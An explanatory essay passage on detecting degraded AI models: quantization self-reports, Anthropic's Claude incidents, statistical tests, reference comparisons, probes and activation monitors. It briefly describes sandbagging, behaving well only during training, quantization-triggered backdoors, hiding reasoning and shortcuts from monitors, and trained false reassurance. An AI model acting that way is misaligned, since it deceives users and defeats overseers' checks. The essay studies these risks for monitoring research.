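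The smaller model then named its format correctly in 3,125 of 3,128 trials and the larger one in 3,095 of 3,128. The questions were in six languages and included new wordings. Scores on a mathematics test did not change significantly.

Dai and Fan also tested whether the answers came from the added circuit. When they cancelled the signal from the attention head in a retrained copy of the smaller model, correct answers fell from 216 of 216 to 71. When they replaced one format's pattern with another's, both models usually named the second format. With training alone, and without the special token and the attention head, the smaller model answered only 61% correctly and could not tell the four most precise formats apart.

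The circuit works only under the conditions it was built for. On three other combinations of hardware and software, the models were right in 44–78% of trials. Many of the files people download mix several formats, and the models often named these wrongly. Two copies of the smaller model were trained in the same way, but one called a popular file 16-bit and the other called it 4-bit. If the chat software leaves out the special token, the model still names a format, usually the wrong one, instead of reporting that its gauge is missing.

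A model that can recognise its own condition could also misuse the ability. Izawa and colleagues warn that it might deliberately do badly in a test. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that developers sometimes use dropout in training but not afterwards, so a model that recognises dropout might behave well only during training. Dai and Fan add that someone could use a circuit like theirs to trigger harmful behaviour only after quantization, when the developer has finished testing.

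Even a correct report of a model's precision doesn't tell a user whether to trust an answer. Precision is more like a driver's BAC than a measure of how well he is driving. Rounding Qwen3-32B to 4 bits lowered its score on the same exam by anywhere from 1.3 to 43.3 points, depending on the method, so a correct report of "4-bit" would not reveal whether the model was nearly normal or close to useless. Dai and Fan acknowledge that their models cannot judge how much their precision harms their performance, and leave that to later work. None of the six studies asked a model to estimate how much worse it was performing than usual.

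## How can degraded AI systems be checked, and where does the comparison with people break down?

Researchers damage models on purpose, but models in commercial use also get worse by accident. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, began to complain that its answers had got worse. By late August, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, developers were sharing examples of poor code and contradictory replies on Reddit, X and YouTube. Some suspected that Anthropic was throttling the models or had quietly changed them.

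The cause was three separate faults in the systems that run the models. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of the incident, dates this fault from 5 August to 4 September and says it got worse from 29 August. In the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The second, a wrong setting on some servers, put odd characters and broken code into answers for four to nine days, depending on the model. The third was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. It disrupted the step that picks out the most probable next tokens, so the system chose poor ones too often.

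Anthropic's own tests did not catch the faults at first. The company runs Claude on three makes of chip, and each fault had different symptoms on different chips, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic says detailed reports from users helped it isolate the faults. It promised to run more sensitive tests in more places.

Regular users had an advantage over the model because they remembered how Claude had handled similar work in July. A model normally starts each conversation with no record of the others. While answering a misrouted request, it could not tell that requests sent to the right servers were getting better answers.

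### Claude Code in 2026

Something similar happened the following spring to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Dates (2026) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March – 7 April | Quicker but less capable |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive |
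| Instruction to write less | 16 – 20 April | Worse code |

The bug came closest to an impairment in the ordinary sense. Claude Code keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. To save users money, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone resumed a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software kept deleting it at every later step, and the model continued working with hardly any record of why it had started. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test did not catch the bug. It arose only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff. Finding the cause took more than a week.

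The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish the complaints about Claude Code from the usual variation in feedback. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. One user said that such responses make people question the quality of their own work.

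Outside estimates of the decline were inconclusive. Nolan quotes the head of a security firm who put the fall in code quality at 47%. She also cites tests by another firm, Veracode, in which the newest Claude model introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for an older one. The difference is very small, and the tests compared two models rather than one model before and after the changes. A check for degradation has to use the same questions each time and a fixed reference.

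Anthropic also later tested whether its models could have caught the bug by reviewing the code that introduced it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, and Opus 4.6 did not. So a model can help find a fault in the system it runs on, but Opus 4.7 did this by reading the code, as a human programmer would, rather than by noticing anything about its own condition.

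### How many test questions does it take?

The simplest outside check is to give the model a fixed set of questions on a schedule and compare its scores. However, even an undamaged model does not always give the same answers. Computers round numbers as they go, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the system is processing, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the accuracy of undamaged reasoning models varied by up to 9% for such reasons.

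Their solution is to compare two runs question by question. Questions that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, give no evidence of a change, so only the answers that flip count. If the model has not changed, a flip from right to wrong is as likely as one from wrong to right. If 65 out of 100 flips went from right to wrong, the model would almost certainly have got worse, because chance alone would produce at least 65 flips in that direction less than 0.2% of the time.

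Suppose an operator wants to detect a fall from 90% to 87% correct. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall of that size. From the formulas in Kübler and colleagues' paper, she needs roughly:

number of questions ≈ share of answers that flip × (2.49 ÷ size of the fall)²

The 2.49 is the sum of two distances on a bell curve, 1.645 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%. If 10% of answers flip, with 6.5% going from right to wrong and 3.5% the other way, she needs 0.10 × (2.49 ÷ 0.03)², or about 690 questions. If only 5% flip, there is less noise and about 345 are enough. With only 100 questions and 10% of answers flipping, she would miss the fall three times out of four. If she gave each version different questions and compared the overall scores, she would need about 1,400 for each.

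If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a daily check would raise about 18 false alarms a year. To reduce the risk to one in 1,000 per test, the operator would need to ask about 1,700 questions a day. Alcohol sensors in cars have the same problem, because even a small error rate matters when nearly all the cases are normal.

Faults that affect only some requests are much harder to detect. Suppose, as a hypothetical figure, that misrouted requests got answers that were 20 percentage points less accurate. In the worst hour of the 2025 incident, when 16% of requests were affected, overall accuracy would have fallen by about 3 points, and testing the service with 690 questions during that hour would usually have revealed the drop. If the fault had affected 1% of requests, accuracy would have fallen by only 0.2 points. Detecting that would take about 155,000 questions, even though the people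 who got the bad answers might notice at once.

Operators can reduce the cost by leaving out questions that hardly ever flip. Kübler and colleagues cut one standard test almost in half this way and kept most of the informative questions. With enough questions, their method can detect falls as small as 0.3%. But a fixed test can only reveal a fault that it triggers. Single questions would not have exposed the Claude Code bug, however many were asked, because it appeared only after an hour's pause in a longer session.

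### Comparing outputs with a reference copy

An operator can also detect a change without knowing any right answers. In the method that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed, the tester collects several answers to each prompt from a service and several from a trusted copy of the model. The tester then measures how similar the texts are within each set and between the two sets:

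difference = similarity within set 1 + similarity within set 2 − 2 × similarity between the sets

If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets should resemble each other as much as answers within the same set do, and the result will be close to zero. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected a changed model 77.4% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those from Meta's published weights.

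The eleven were not necessarily worse. Some providers quantize a model to save money, while others add a hidden watermark or train it further, and any of these can change its answers. A difference is a reason to run a second test, with known right answers, to see whether the model got worse.

The method also requires a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can download Llama, but only Anthropic can run a reference copy of Claude. Anthropic's customers could save a large batch of answers while the service seems to be working well and compare later answers with that batch, although they could not be sure that the first batch was normal.

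### Fingerprints and probes

Operators can see a model's activations as well as its text. Dai and Fan mention a method by Ong and colleagues that condenses the activations into a short code, called a hash. Someone with a trusted copy of the model can feed it the same text and check whether the hashes match. If they don't, the model, the prompt or the numerical precision has changed.

Looking up an AI system's settings can miss degradation. Settings record what someone intended the system to do, as Dai and Fan point out, and a faulty processor or a software bug can make it do something else. Counting a person's drinks has the same weakness compared with a breath test.

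A fingerprint would have been little help with two of the three changes to Claude Code, because Anthropic already knew about them. It had deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning and told the model to write less, but it misjudged how much these changes would matter to users.

Linear probes can sometimes identify what kind of change has occurred. Dai and Fan trained one to recognise which of nine number formats an unmodified model with 1.7 billion weights was running in. It identified most of the coarser formats almost perfectly at every layer, but could barely distinguish the three finest. For those, it was right 60% of the time at the first layer and did no better than guessing by the middle of the network. The activations differ by less than 1% in those three formats, compared with 2% to over 100% in the others. The probe works best on the largest disturbances, where an operator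 probably needs it most. However, training a probe this way requires examples of each kind of change, which nobody has for a compiler bug that is still undiscovered.

### Translating activations into text

Newer tools are meant to describe a model's activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to work as a pair. The first turns a set of activations into a short text, and the second tries to recover the activations from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activations are close to the originals, so the text has to contain information about them. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers used this method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

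The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, so a text can be plausible but wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings by other methods.

Over the past year, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved from aiming mainly to understand neural networks completely to concentrating more on work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is a concern that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their output will miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The team therefore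 considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read models' activations directly.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

Lindsey's team is mainly looking for unwanted behaviour, such as attempts to hide a forbidden action. A monitor for bad intentions might not react to a model that makes mistakes only because its weights were badly rounded. The translation method could perhaps still help. A pair trained on an intact model's activations might reconstruct damaged activations poorly, so a jump in the reconstruction error would act as a warning. Researchers would have to test whether an unusual topic causes the same jump.

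### A copy that never gets tired

Most of these checks rely on a comparison that is impossible with a person. An operator can start an intact copy of a model, ask it 690 questions, delete it and start again. The first round has no effect on the new copy, whereas practice can hide a person's impairment in a second test. A person would also tire while answering that many questions.

This advantage depends on copying the whole system, not only the weights. The six faults in 2025 and 2026 were in the servers, software and instructions around the model, and none of them changed Claude's weights. Anthropic's staff had been using versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one, and the company has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

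The comparison with drunk or sleepy people therefore fits these cases less well than it fits quantization. During the Claude Code bug, the model was more like a healthy doctor whose notes keep disappearing. Asking her whether she feels well would not reveal the problem, but asking whether she can find her notes might.

A fault in a commercial model also affects many conversations at once, so thousands of people can compare their experiences, whereas a drunk driver's passengers see only one driver. But the driver's friends know how he normally behaves, while a new customer of an AI company doesn't know how good the model's answers were last month.

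### Reports shaped by training

People learn what to admit. The bus drivers who hid their illness from their company had presumably learned that honesty could harm them, but they still knew they were ill and could have told a friend. When developers train a model, they change the system that produces the report, and the model may then give the same answer to everyone.

Suppose developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it might learn to take them without mentioning them. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would see the same improvement in both cases.

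Training could make reports of damage unreliable in the same way. If a company rewarded its model for reassuring worried customers, the model might learn to report that it was working normally whatever its condition. Training can also make reports more accurate, as it did when Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen to report disturbances. The effect depends on whether developers reward the model for matching an answer they know to be true or for giving the answer they would like to hear.

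### Models that act drunk

A prompt can easily make a model talk as if it were impaired. In *LLMs on Drugs*, Doudkin (2025) gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, 100 multiple-choice science questions under each of five conditions. In four of them, a sentence before the question told the model to answer as if it had taken a drug. The alcohol version called for a loose, conversational style. The model had to finish with the letter of its answer, and Doudkin counted a missing letter as wrong.

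| Condition | Correct, out of 100 | No answer letter | Correct, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 45 | 21 | 57% |
| Cannabis | 30 | 38 | 48% |
| Cocaine | 21 | 55 | 47% |
| LSD | 19 | 53 | 40% |
| Alcohol | 10 | 60 | 25% |

The alcohol sentence cut accuracy from 0.45 to 0.10, largely because the model trailed off before answering. If that had been the only effect, the 40 answers it did finish should have been right about as often as without the sentence, so 23 would have been correct, but only 10 were. Unfinished answers therefore account for roughly 22 of the 35 percentage points lost.

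The rest may not be a loss of reasoning either. Doudkin's program took the first answer letter it found, so it might have read "A" at the start of a chatty reply as a choice of option A. The 25% correct is what random letters would score on four-option questions. The model may also have finished a different mix of easy and hard questions in each condition.

The sentence changed the kind of text the model was set to produce, but not its weights or arithmetic. Removing the sentence would return the model to normal at once. An actor who slurs his lines to play a drunk is doing much the same thing, and his performance is not evidence of how alcohol affects people. If a model prompted this way produced output saying that it felt drunk, that output would only repeat its instructions.

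People are also affected by what they believe they have drunk, so many alcohol experiments include a placebo. An equivalent experiment with a model would test an intact copy and a quantized copy, telling each in some trials that it was intact and in others that it was quantized. If the copies' reports matched what they had been told, the reports would be worthless as evidence of their condition.

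### What undamaged models know about themselves

A damaged model is unlikely to judge its own performance better than an intact one, so it matters how well intact models judge theirs. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this without asking models to describe themselves. Models have learned from a vast amount of human writing about inner states, so they can describe themselves convincingly whether or not the descriptions are accurate.

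Ackerman borrowed an idea from experiments that let animals skip a trial when they are unsure. In his Delegate Game, a model is given a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, whose earlier results it has seen. The aim is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. A model that can judge its own ability should keep the questions it would get right and pass the others to its teammate. Ackerman had already asked each model the same questions separately, so he knew which ones it could answer correctly.

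Models could also do well by passing on questions that look hard to anyone, such as long ones. Ackerman statistically removed the influence of such features and measured the remaining link between a model's ability to answer a question and its decision to keep it. The best result among 17 models and four question sets was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Many models did better than chance on some sets, but few did so on all four.

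The results were weak partly because the probabilities that models assigned to their answers separated right from wrong only poorly to moderately well. When Ackerman measured how closely the models' decisions followed those probabilities, rather than the correctness of the answers, the best result rose to almost 0.5.

Some models also failed to act on the information they had. The models gave a teammate more questions when it was better, but a few rarely gave it any, even when it had a perfect record. Ackerman suspects that their training discouraged deferring. A driver who knows he is tired but still won't hand over the keys has a similar problem.

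In a second game, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked them to answer again. They could not see the earlier answer, so to avoid repeating it they had to work out what they would have said. Some recent models could do this to a modest extent. The models that did well had not always done well in the first game, which suggests that the two abilities are separate.

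The newest model in these experiments dates from August 2025. More recent models generally did better than older ones, so today's may do better still. But the weak results make damaged models harder to study, because a poor baseline leaves little room for decline, as in Sundelin and colleagues' experiment. Before blaming quantization when a model declines to answer the wrong questions, a researcher would have to show that the intact version declined the right ones.
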